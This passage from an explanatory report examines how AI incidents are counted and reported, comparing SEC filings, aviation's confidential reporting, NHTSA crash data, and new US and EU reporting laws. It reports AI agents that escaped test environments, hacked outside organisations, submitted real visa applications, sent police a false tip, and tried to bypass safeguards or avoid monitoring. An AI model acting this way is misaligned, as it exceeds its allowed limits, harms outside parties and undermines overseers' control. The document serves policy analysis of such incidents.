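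The inequality describes a deliberate choice, but much under-reporting isn't deliberate. A state coordinator may, for example, never have heard about a death. Independent tallies also raise the chance of discovery much more for a driverless-car crash on a busy street than for a hidden penalty on certain postcodes in a credit-scoring model, where they hardly raise it at all. So the pressure to report is strongest for the harms that journalists were most likely to find anyway.

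### What companies tell investors

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main ones are an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (10-Q) and reports of major events between them (8-K). The 10-K's "risk factors" section covers the most significant risks to the company. A company that makes false or incomplete disclosures can face SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or even criminal charges, as *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) explains. The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2024 and obtained $8.2 billion in financial remedies.

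Securities filings are one of the few places where American companies have a legal duty to disclose the risks of their AI. But the duty covers only "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important in deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. A company therefore has to disclose harm to other people only if that harm might cost it money.

Two studies from late 2026 checked whether known AI incidents appeared in these filings. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) took 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) that involved 21 listed American companies and searched each company's filings from the 12 months after each incident.

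| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit or investigation that resulted from it | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only a general warning about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The incidents that did appear had mostly cost the company money or led to legal trouble. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing its algorithm-assisted business of buying and selling homes. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its driverless-car company. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content appeared, nor did any of the 57 generative AI errors.

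Only 84 of the 278 general warnings matched both the technology and the kind of harm in the incident. The middle categories involve some judgement, and a second coder disagreed about all three of the "lawsuit or investigation" cases. But when the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents classed as undisclosed, they found no disclosure that their search had missed.

Allmendinger and colleagues used a larger set of incidents, merged from three databases, and got a similar result. Companies had reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves, or 1.7%. For 950 incidents, half the total, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved, either in the filings in force when the incident began or in its next regular filing. The study counted the other half as disclosed even if a filing had only a general sentence about that type of risk.

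Disclosure varied widely by type of harm. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as software errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In one incident from the second group, changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that such harms seldom become a financial risk for companies because they rarely give any one person a claim against the company.

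Companies have been adding more AI warnings, and the share of incidents whose type of risk went undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But Chincholikar and Chawla found no upward trend in disclosures of actual incidents or their legal consequences, and Allmendinger and colleagues found that only 1% of incidents led a company to revise its warnings to refer to what had happened.

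The two studies do not independently confirm each other, because both drew on AIID and a few companies dominate both. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents in the smaller study, and those four plus Amazon account for 76% of the larger one.

### Why missing from a filing does not mean hidden

Every incident in both studies was already public, so neither study can show how many incidents companies kept secret.

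Companies can have ordinary reasons for leaving an incident out. A misleading AI-generated image in Google Search may embarrass Alphabet without affecting the value of its shares. A company may also have disclosed the incident elsewhere. After one of its cars had an accident in October 2023, for example, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles and filed a report with the federal road safety regulator. In 22 of Chincholikar and Chawla's 307 cases, the listed company had only hosted someone else's content or had no clear role in the incident.

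Leaving out an incident can still break the law. For example, a company may mislead investors if it describes a risk as hypothetical when the harm has already occurred. Allmendinger and colleagues point to several SEC cases of this kind, including one from 2019 in which Facebook agreed to pay $100 million over its warnings about the misuse of user data. In these cases, the SEC penalizes companies for misleading shareholders, not for failing to tell the people harmed.

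SEC filings would be a poor basis for a count even if companies were more candid in them. Of the 9,001 incidents Allmendinger and colleagues started with, 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI, which was not among the filers they studied, was linked to more incidents than any of those filers except Alphabet. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues propose adding an AI incident item to Form 8-K, modelled on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rules, and bringing more large private firms into public reporting. These changes would close part of the gap, but the new item would still cover only incidents that matter to investors.

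### The legal risk of keeping records

Many companies have a legal reason to avoid writing down AI failures at all, let alone publishing them. McGregor, who founded AIID, points out that anyone suing for damages has to establish a harm, and that their lawyers would want the company's own written account of what went wrong. The companies that understand AI failures best therefore have the most reason not to document them.

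The threat of legal liability has become more real. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, a result that could affect about 2,000 similar lawsuits. A company that expects to end up in court has more reason to avoid describing harms, in internal memos as well as in press releases, so some harms may never be properly recorded.

McGregor says many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes as harm reports without using the word "harm". He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could make products safer, but it would give outsiders no data for counting harms.

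### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation has found a way to get people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. The crew told their employer, but the industry had no system for warning other airlines, according to a NASA presentation (2021).

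The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. NASA took over handling the reports the next year, because pilots were more likely to trust an agency that could not punish them. Through the programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can confidentially tell NASA about anything they think was unsafe.

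They get limited immunity in return. The FAA may still find that someone broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence if, as NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out:

- the violation was accidental;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

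Reporters can prove they filed a report because NASA returns the part of the form with their name on it, stamped with the date. NASA's analysts may first phone the reporter with questions. They then remove anything that could identify the people involved and destroy the original.

In the inequality, confidentiality reduces what a reporter stands to lose by disclosing, and the waiver adds a benefit. A pilot who has drifted off the assigned altitude and suspects that a controller noticed has a good reason to file within 10 days.

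By the end of 2023, ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts. One 2023 alert concerned confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, where staff agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an active one. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, prepared in 2025, estimates that about 126,000 aviation reports will arrive each year and that processing them will cost roughly $3 million, or $24 each. About 107,000 of those reports come through airlines, which forward their employees' reports. NASA predicts a "significant loss of safety data" if the legal protections ended.

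### Why ASRS cannot measure frequency

Although ASRS receives many reports, the FAA and NASA both warn against using them to work out trends or how common different events are. Some people have never heard of the system, and the motivation to report varies across the industry. Most accounts go unverified, and even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence.

The number of reports can change for reasons other than how dangerous flying is. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in the aviation reference work SKYbrary, notes that automatic monitoring of flight data may also be changing what pilots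 send in, because many airlines encourage crews to explain an event once the equipment has flagged it.

Fewer than 20% of reports are entered into the public database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. ASRS forwards accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, instead of processing them itself. AI incident databases, by contrast, include fatal crashes along with much less serious events.

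Reporting can be nearly complete for some kinds of event. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems. One likely reason is that these collisions are rarely anyone's fault. Another is that reports come from more than ten separate sources, so if the pilot forgets to report a collision, someone else may still do it.

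### Could AI companies have something similar?

The non-profit MITRE already has a confidential channel for AI, a site where companies can report attacks such as tampering with a model or cloning a voice, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. McGregor thinks governments should also begin with security incidents, because governments have decades of experience collecting reports of software vulnerabilities and companies are less likely to fight the idea. A company that reports an attack can present itself as a victim, which is harder when its chatbot has given dangerous advice.

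Aviation's policy of offering immunity in exchange for reports would be difficult to copy for that second kind of case. The FAA can offer immunity because it would otherwise punish the pilot itself. AI engineers have no licence for a regulator to suspend, and their employers most fear a lawsuit from the people harmed. A regulator can promise not to fine a company that reports, but it would take legislation to stop a bereaved family from using the report in court, and many people would object to such a law.

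Wei and Heim describe a more general conflict between learning from mistakes and holding companies responsible for them. People will not volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them, so schemes that try to do both are rare. Wei and Heim suggest a separate system for each purpose, possibly with several channels for different groups. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes, for dispatchers, flight attendants, technicians and others.

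In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose dividing reports by severity. Companies would have to report a short list of clearly defined, serious events and could volunteer lesser ones. They warn that a broad or vague duty could lead companies to comply only superficially or to overwhelm the agency with poor reports. Voluntary reporting alone has also failed. CSET found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had led to missing incidents and to data that researchers could not compare.

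### Employees who report

People inside an institution can disagree about whether to report. An engineer who finds a serious fault may want to report it when her employer does not, but her personal incentives seem much worse than the institution's. She could lose her job, while most of the benefit would go to people she has never met.

ASRS deals with part of this problem by accepting reports directly from individuals. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues that the best way to find out why people acted as they did is to ask them, and that most will answer if their identities stay secret. A sister scheme for railways goes further by protecting workers from action by their employers, under agreements with the railway companies.

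Protection for AI workers is patchier. California's SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or violating SB 53 itself. The employees must reasonably believe what they report, and must take it to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. The provision would not protect an engineer who raised concerns about biased hiring software, and it does not cover reports to private evaluators.

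A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 centred on talking to a private evaluator. The company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

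The three researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how they had communicated with METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, but he said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

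The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company can have legitimate reasons to restrict sensitive information, but a rule about how employees talk to outsiders can also stop bad news from getting out. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, some other employees will say less if they believe they could lose their jobs over a conversation with an evaluator.

### When honest reporters look worst

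Institutions that report openly can also look worse than those that don't when outsiders compare them. A ranking of states by the police killings in the FBI's homicide reports would have put Florida among the safest, because Florida had sent the FBI no data.

The same thing can happen to AI companies. When OpenAI published an estimate of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal thinking, AIID's editors added an entry about it. A chatbot company that never measured the problem, or kept its results private, would have given them nothing to record.

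Suppose two companies have similar numbers of users. In a year, the first causes 100 harms and reports 80, while the second causes 200 and reports 20. A ranking based on their reports would make the first look four times as harmful, though it caused half as many harms. If customers and regulators trusted the ranking, the first company would have a strong incentive to report less the following year.

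Hiding the names of those who report removes the penalty for doing so, which is one reason ASRS protects everyone involved in an event, not only the person who files. But it also prevents comparisons between companies, so people couldn't use such a database to find out which chatbot is safest.

Requiring every company to report the same narrow set of serious events, as Gailmard and colleagues recommend, makes comparison fairer as long as somebody checks for omissions. Independent tallies can help with that. Suppose journalists find 50 harms at each of the two imaginary companies, and the first had already reported 40 of its 50 while the second had reported five. Publishing those shares (80% and 10%) next to the totals would show that the second company's low number reflects poor reporting. The check is imperfect because a company could report whatever the press is likely to find and leave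 out the rest.

Investors may also reward honesty to some extent. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. But that research concerns general warnings about risk, which are much less damaging to a company than admitting to a particular harm.

Outside testing avoids the problem because every company faces the same test, whether or not it is candid. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a case in which independent researchers publicly named companies whose AI systems had higher error rates for some groups of people than for others. The companies then narrowed the gaps.

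## What governments require AI companies to report

Several governments require AI companies to report some kinds of harm. Most of these laws are too new to have produced public figures, but a US order on crashes involving automated driving dates from 2021.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that scores job applicants | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread violation or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National regulators | Set by each country | No routine publication |
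| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office | €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher | No routine publication |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency services office; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour reports | $1 million per violation | Yearly anonymised summary |
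| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers of the most powerful models | 72 hours | State oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yearly report from the office |
| US order on automated driving | Named carmakers and operators | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for lesser crashes of driverless cars | Federal road-safety regulator | About $28,000 a day per violation, up to about $139 million | Individual records with some fields hidden |

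Article 73 covers the widest range of everyday harms, but it will probably supply little data for some time. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. An EU simplification package, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the rules that define high-risk systems to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

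### Crash reports for automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued its order in June 2021 to more than 100 companies. The order covers driverless cars, such as Waymo's taxis, and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake while a person supervises.

A company must consider reporting a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so switching it off at the last moment doesn't remove the crash from the count. No one has to decide whether the software was to blame. If a driver runs into the back of a robotaxi at a red light, the crash can go into the same file as one in which the robotaxi ran the light. Reporting crashes regardless of blame makes the data more consistent, but it also means the total can include crashes that AI didn't cause.

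Originally, companies had one day to report a crash that involved a death, a trip to hospital, a deployed airbag, a towed vehicle, or a pedestrian or cyclist. They had to send an update within ten days. Companies reported less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly, and a company with nothing to report had to say so, which let NHTSA tell companies with no crashes from those that had failed to reply.

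NHTSA relaxed the rules in June 2025. It extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes to five days and stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed. It also exempted minor driverless crashes that caused less than about $1,000 of property damage.

Counts from before and after these changes can't be compared directly. Suppose carmakers had been reporting 100 driver-assistance crashes a month, 30 of them only because someone towed a vehicle. The new count would be 70, even if the number of crashes stayed the same. A researcher could roughly correct for this, because the older records show whether a vehicle was towed. The $1,000 threshold is harder to apply to older crashes, because those records show only whether there was property damage, not how much.

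### What outsiders can check in the crash data

The order covers only crashes that a company knows about. In the first batch of driver-assistance data, for July 2021 to mid-May 2022, Tesla reported 273 of the 392 crashes and Honda reported 90. Tesla had many cars using these systems, but it could also receive crash data directly from them. Some other carmakers might not hear of a crash unless the owner complained, so they could look safer because they reported fewer of their crashes.

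Long-term trends are also hard to interpret when reporting becomes compulsory partway through. CSET wrote in 2024 that crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot had increased significantly between 2019 and 2023, to more than 736. NHTSA's order took effect halfway through that period, so some of the increase may have come from better reporting.

NHTSA publishes individual records, but companies can ask it to hide three fields as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Through 2025 Tesla routinely had these fields hidden, while Waymo let the public read its accounts. Outsiders could count Tesla's reported crashes and see how badly people were hurt, but often could not tell what the car had done.

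They can still compare the records with police reports, news stories and the separate collision reports that California has required from companies testing driverless cars. NHTSA also does its own checks, and in August 2025 it opened an inquiry into Tesla after receiving reports of crashes that had happened months earlier. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

The best-known failure under the order was an incomplete report. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

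California's motor vehicle department said it learned about the dragging from another government agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

The omission did not change the number of crashes in NHTSA's data, but it hid the part of the crash for which Cruise's software was most clearly responsible. Someone checking only that every crash had a report would have found nothing wrong. The fines were small for a company owned by General Motors, and losing the permits probably hurt Cruise more.

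### State laws with few qualifying incidents

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The state attorney general enforces its fines, which can reach $1 million per violation, according to ZDNET's *Can one state save us from AI disaster?*

The law exempts incident reports from California's public-records act, according to the text reproduced by AGORA, so the public will learn little from each one. The emergency services office must instead publish anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Its first public report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

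That first report may contain very little. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment has clearly met the law's threshold, which generally requires death, injury or catastrophe. From the beginning of 2027, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will shorten the deadline to 72 hours. Both use essentially the same definition, so companies will have to report qualifying incidents sooner but won't necessarily report more of them.

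SB 53 lets members of the public submit reports, but the emergency office must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. The office can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead of its own. Such a rule need not require companies to tell California anything, so the state's count could have gaps.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policies. The report says California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. If the reporting threshold excludes nearly all incidents, the law will produce little of that evidence.

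### Europe's first enforcement test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets no fixed number of days for reporting, but a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to people's health. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can also restrict access to the market.

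The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents about the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

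Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases, because it has a research exemption and the agents escaped during tests. The Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that it isn't binding. If the exemption is as broad as some lawyers argue, Article 55 wouldn't cover many of the incidents that have caused the most concern in 2026.

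Even so, the investigation goes further than the US Justice Department did when states failed to report deaths in custody. An official body received an account, judged it incomplete and demanded more information, although the public still can't see the answers.

### The federal channel in the United States

Companies have sometimes been slow to disclose incidents, even to the organisations their models affected. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

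Anthropic prompted the White House to act by disclosing that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to complete a practice form, but the form failed to load, so the model found the real one online and used that instead. The department processed none of the applications.

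On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that doing so was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it gave no details of how the task force would enforce the demand or punish a company that did not report. The statement referred to a memorandum of understanding with the companies, not to a law requiring them to report.

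The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. Soon afterwards, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. Three of the practices concern reporting: telling those affected, notifying the government and sharing information with the public.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits or safeguards its operator set. The definition doesn't require the agent to harm anyone, or even to affect anyone outside the company. The visa applications fit this definition well, though they would be far from meeting California's. The agencies also define a near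 miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident.

A federal count based on this definition could include thousands of harmless events inside laboratories. But it would omit much of what the AI Incident Database collects, because a fraudster who clones a voice, or an employer whose software scores applicants unfairly, may be using an AI system as its operator intended. The definition also excludes cases in which an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving.

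By mid-November the task force had advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage companies to report critical security incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This resembles the protection that American aviation offers pilots, but advice to agencies gives companies less certainty than a written rule, and it wouldn't stop private lawsuits. Michael was still working with the companies on the reporting procedures.

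Congress could make the reporting channel compulsory. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) suggests a reporting law as one way to prevent further testing failures, which he attributes to badly secured test environments rather than to models outsmarting their developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three major bills on advanced AI were pending in Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

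### Tens of thousands of incidents under investigation

The companies' own records could contain far more incidents than the public databases. On 26 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Her unnamed sources described the companies' models doing things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing safeguards, hijacking websites or trying to avoid monitoring.

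This figure mixed internal tests with real use, and successful attempts with failed ones, so it was not a count of confirmed harms. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make their models misbehave. Mills reported that most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm, but gave no number for those that had. In one of the harmful cases that had become public, OpenAI agents leaked online 53 images from ChatGPT users.

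Companies that run hundreds of thousands of tests can easily record a large number of incidents. If a company ran 400,000 tests and its models misbehaved in 5% of them, it would record 20,000 incidents, even if no one outside the company was affected. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a secure test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment. The company had designed the task so that the model could complete it only by escaping, so that rate can't be applied to ordinary use.

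Dividing the roughly 1,800 entries in the AI Incident Database by the Axios figure of "tens of thousands" would also give a misleading estimate of the database's coverage. The database mostly contains public events with alleged harm or near harm, while the companies were investigating a much wider range of behaviour. The Axios figure does show that the companies held many records that outsiders had not seen. A useful public version of those records would separate tests from real use, attempts from successes, and harmless events from harmful ones.

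OpenAI has taken a small step in this direction with a voluntary framework for reporting AI misalignment, which it released along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Six chosen examples can't show how common such incidents are.

### Does a legal duty cure undercounting?

The Death in Custody Reporting Act of 2000 required states to report arrest-related deaths, but states had little power over the police departments that held the records, and deaths were still undercounted. AI laws avoid this mistake by requiring the developer to report. Only a few companies develop the most powerful models, compared with about 18,000 police agencies, so a regulator can contact each developer.

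A developer may have no record of an incident, because it can't see what people do with a model once they have downloaded it. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore argue that reporting duties should extend to the companies that build on and deploy these models. They also criticise New York for deciding who must report mainly by the resources used in training. A smaller model that controls a computer and makes payments might do more damage than a larger one that only answers questions.

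When the police program received no reports, it also couldn't tell whether there had been no deaths or whether deaths had gone unreported. NHTSA originally solved this problem for driverless cars by requiring companies to file a report even in months without crashes, but SB 53 has no similar rule for critical safety incidents. If a developer reports nothing all year, California's emergency office won't know whether the developer had no qualifying incidents, failed to notice one or decided not to report it.

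The police statute also didn't require anyone to compare the reports with an independent list, and neither does California's SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An annual comparison with the three public AI databases would cost little and reveal at least the most obvious gaps.

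California's anonymised summaries will make outside checks harder. The Marshall Project could check the federal death records only because the government had accidentally released individual entries. If a summary gave only the number of incidents the state had reviewed, nobody could tell whether a known AI incident was among them.

A deadline can't speed up reports of incidents that a company has not discovered. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September and notified the police in early October. If a rule had required companies to report within 72 hours of discovery, the police would still have waited about two months. To shorten the delay before discovery, the laws would need to require monitoring as well as reporting.

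GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, observes that the public learned about recent AI incidents from independent researchers, companies' public disclosures, firms that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators. Reporting laws had not brought those incidents to light.

Legal duties to report can help. Prisons and jails responded almost completely when BJS asked each one directly, and NHTSA's order has produced far more detailed crash data than news reports could. A duty works best for events that are easy to define, that the company is likely to notice, and that somebody else can check. A death in a driverless-car crash meets all three conditions, but a hiring program's unfair rejections may meet none.

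### Combining compulsory, voluntary and public reports

In 2024, CSET proposed a hybrid reporting system with three channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, while anyone else could report harms through a public channel. For example, a company might have to report a driverless-car crash that injured someone, and it could choose to report an agent's harmless escape from a test environment. A member of the public could report a false statement in a patient's medical record.

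Regulators could also check the channels against each other. If patients repeatedly reported problems with a note-taking tool whose developer had reported nothing, a regulator would know to investigate. CSET wants one body to set minimum standards for all the channels, because American states adopted different versions of a list of serious medical errors and nobody could combine their figures into a reliable national count. It also proposes an independent agency to investigate the causes of major AI incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes.

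GovAI recommends much broader compulsory reporting than current state laws require. Companies would have to report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. They would also have to preserve specified data, and independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. To encourage early and honest reports, GovAI suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies from some consequences of what they disclose.

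One objection to requiring reports is the cost. Processing them may be fairly cheap. NASA spends about $24 on each aviation report, and at that price 20,000 AI reports would cost $480,000. But investigating why an agent misbehaved could cost far more, and keeping detailed records would burden a small company more than OpenAI. Matias and Zhang recommend shared infrastructure to lower the cost of reporting.

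It is harder to decide which parts of a report should be confidential. Hoefer warns that a candid report could help someone sue the company, and publishing technical details too early could help attackers exploit a fault. One compromise is to keep the technical account confidential while publishing the company's name, the date, the type of event and the harm. NHTSA's experience suggests that officials should decide what to hide instead of letting companies withhold the same fields every time.

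Too many reports could overwhelm the officials who read them. The EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If companies sent it 20,000 reports, each person would have about 556 to read on top of their other work. A sensible system would require prompt, detailed reports of serious incidents and periodic totals for minor ones, with samples for officials to inspect. Setting the reporting threshold so high that few reports arrive would also reduce the workload, but officials would not learn of near misses that might have warned them of a serious incident.

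Three channels would also produce duplicates. A driverless-car company, a paramedic and a passer-by could all report the same crash, perhaps with different times and descriptions. NHTSA's public files contain more than one report for some crashes, so analysts can't treat each report as a separate event even when reporting is compulsory.

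## Matching records that describe the same event

Anyone who combines two lists has to decide, for every pair of entries, whether both describe the same event. The ARD program had 3,620 killings and the SHR had 3,385. That makes about 12 million pairs, of which at most 3,385 could be true matches. In the spring of 2026, comparing AIID's 1,460 incidents with AIM's 14,530 entries would have meant about 21 million decisions, not counting the search for duplicates within AIM.

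A researcher matching records can make two kinds of mistake. A missed match leaves one event in the combined list twice, while a false match merges two events, so one of them disappears. Suppose two lists have 100 entries each and 40 events appear on both, so together they cover 160 events. If the researcher misses ten of the matches, her combined list has 170 entries. If she finds all 40 but also makes ten false matches, it has 150. If she makes both mistakes, she gets the correct total of 160, but ten events appear twice and ten are missing.

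Stricter matching rules usually produce fewer false matches but miss more true ones. Both errors distort any estimate of the number of cases missing from every list, because that estimate depends on how much the lists overlap.

### Matching killings without names

Feldman and colleagues could look up the people in The Counted by name. RTI, which compared the ARD and SHR records for BJS, could not match them this way because the two files had no name or other unique identifier in common. The files shared only the police agency's code, the year, a date, and the dead person's sex, age and race or Hispanic origin.

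Even these details didn't always mean the same thing. The ARD records had the date of death, while the SHR had only the month in which police reported the killing. Ages in the SHR also clustered around multiples of five, as if officers had often estimated them. Banks and colleagues describe a procedure that allowed for such differences:

1. Two records could match only if they had the same agency code, sex and year. This ruled out nearly all of the 12 million pairs.
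2. Software scored the similarity of each remaining pair from 0 to 1. Date and age together made up two-thirds of the score, and race the other third. Agreement on a common racial category counted for less than agreement on a rare one, because it was more likely to be a coincidence.
3. If a pair agreed on race, had dates no more than 30 days apart and had ages no more than five years apart, the software treated it as a match and ignored weaker candidates. If several SHR records met this standard, it chose one at random, favouring the most similar.
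4. If no record met the standard, the software used the scores as probabilities. It might link the ARD record to a weaker candidate or leave it unmatched.

Each SHR record could match only one ARD record, so the order of processing could affect the result. RTI therefore ran the whole procedure 1,000 times, shuffling the ARD records each time, and averaged the results. It included the variation between runs in the margin of error.

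Here is an invented pair, from an agency whose officers killed only one man that year:

| | ARD record | SHR record |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Millbrook police | Millbrook police |
| Sex | Male | Male |
| Date | 9 March 2007 | March 2007 |
| Age | 34 | 35 |
| Race | Black | Black |

The agency, sex and year agree, so the pair goes on to scoring. RTI set SHR dates to the middle of the month, here 16 March, so the two dates are seven days apart. The ages differ by one year and the race is the same. The records therefore match in all 1,000 runs.

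Now suppose the SHR record gives the man's race as unknown. The pair no longer meets the standard for a certain match. If the closeness of the dates and ages earns 0.9 out of 1, the similarity score is

2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.6,

and the software links the records in about 600 of the 1,000 runs. But if the race is known and the SHR record has the county sheriff's code instead of the Millbrook police's, the score is zero and the records never match, however well everything else agrees.

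### Why agency codes mattered most

About 68% of the 5,324 killings remained unmatched. The yearly share ranged from 60% in 2011 to 76% in 2005. Among the ARD records, 31% had a definite match, about 16% had a probable one, and 54% had none.

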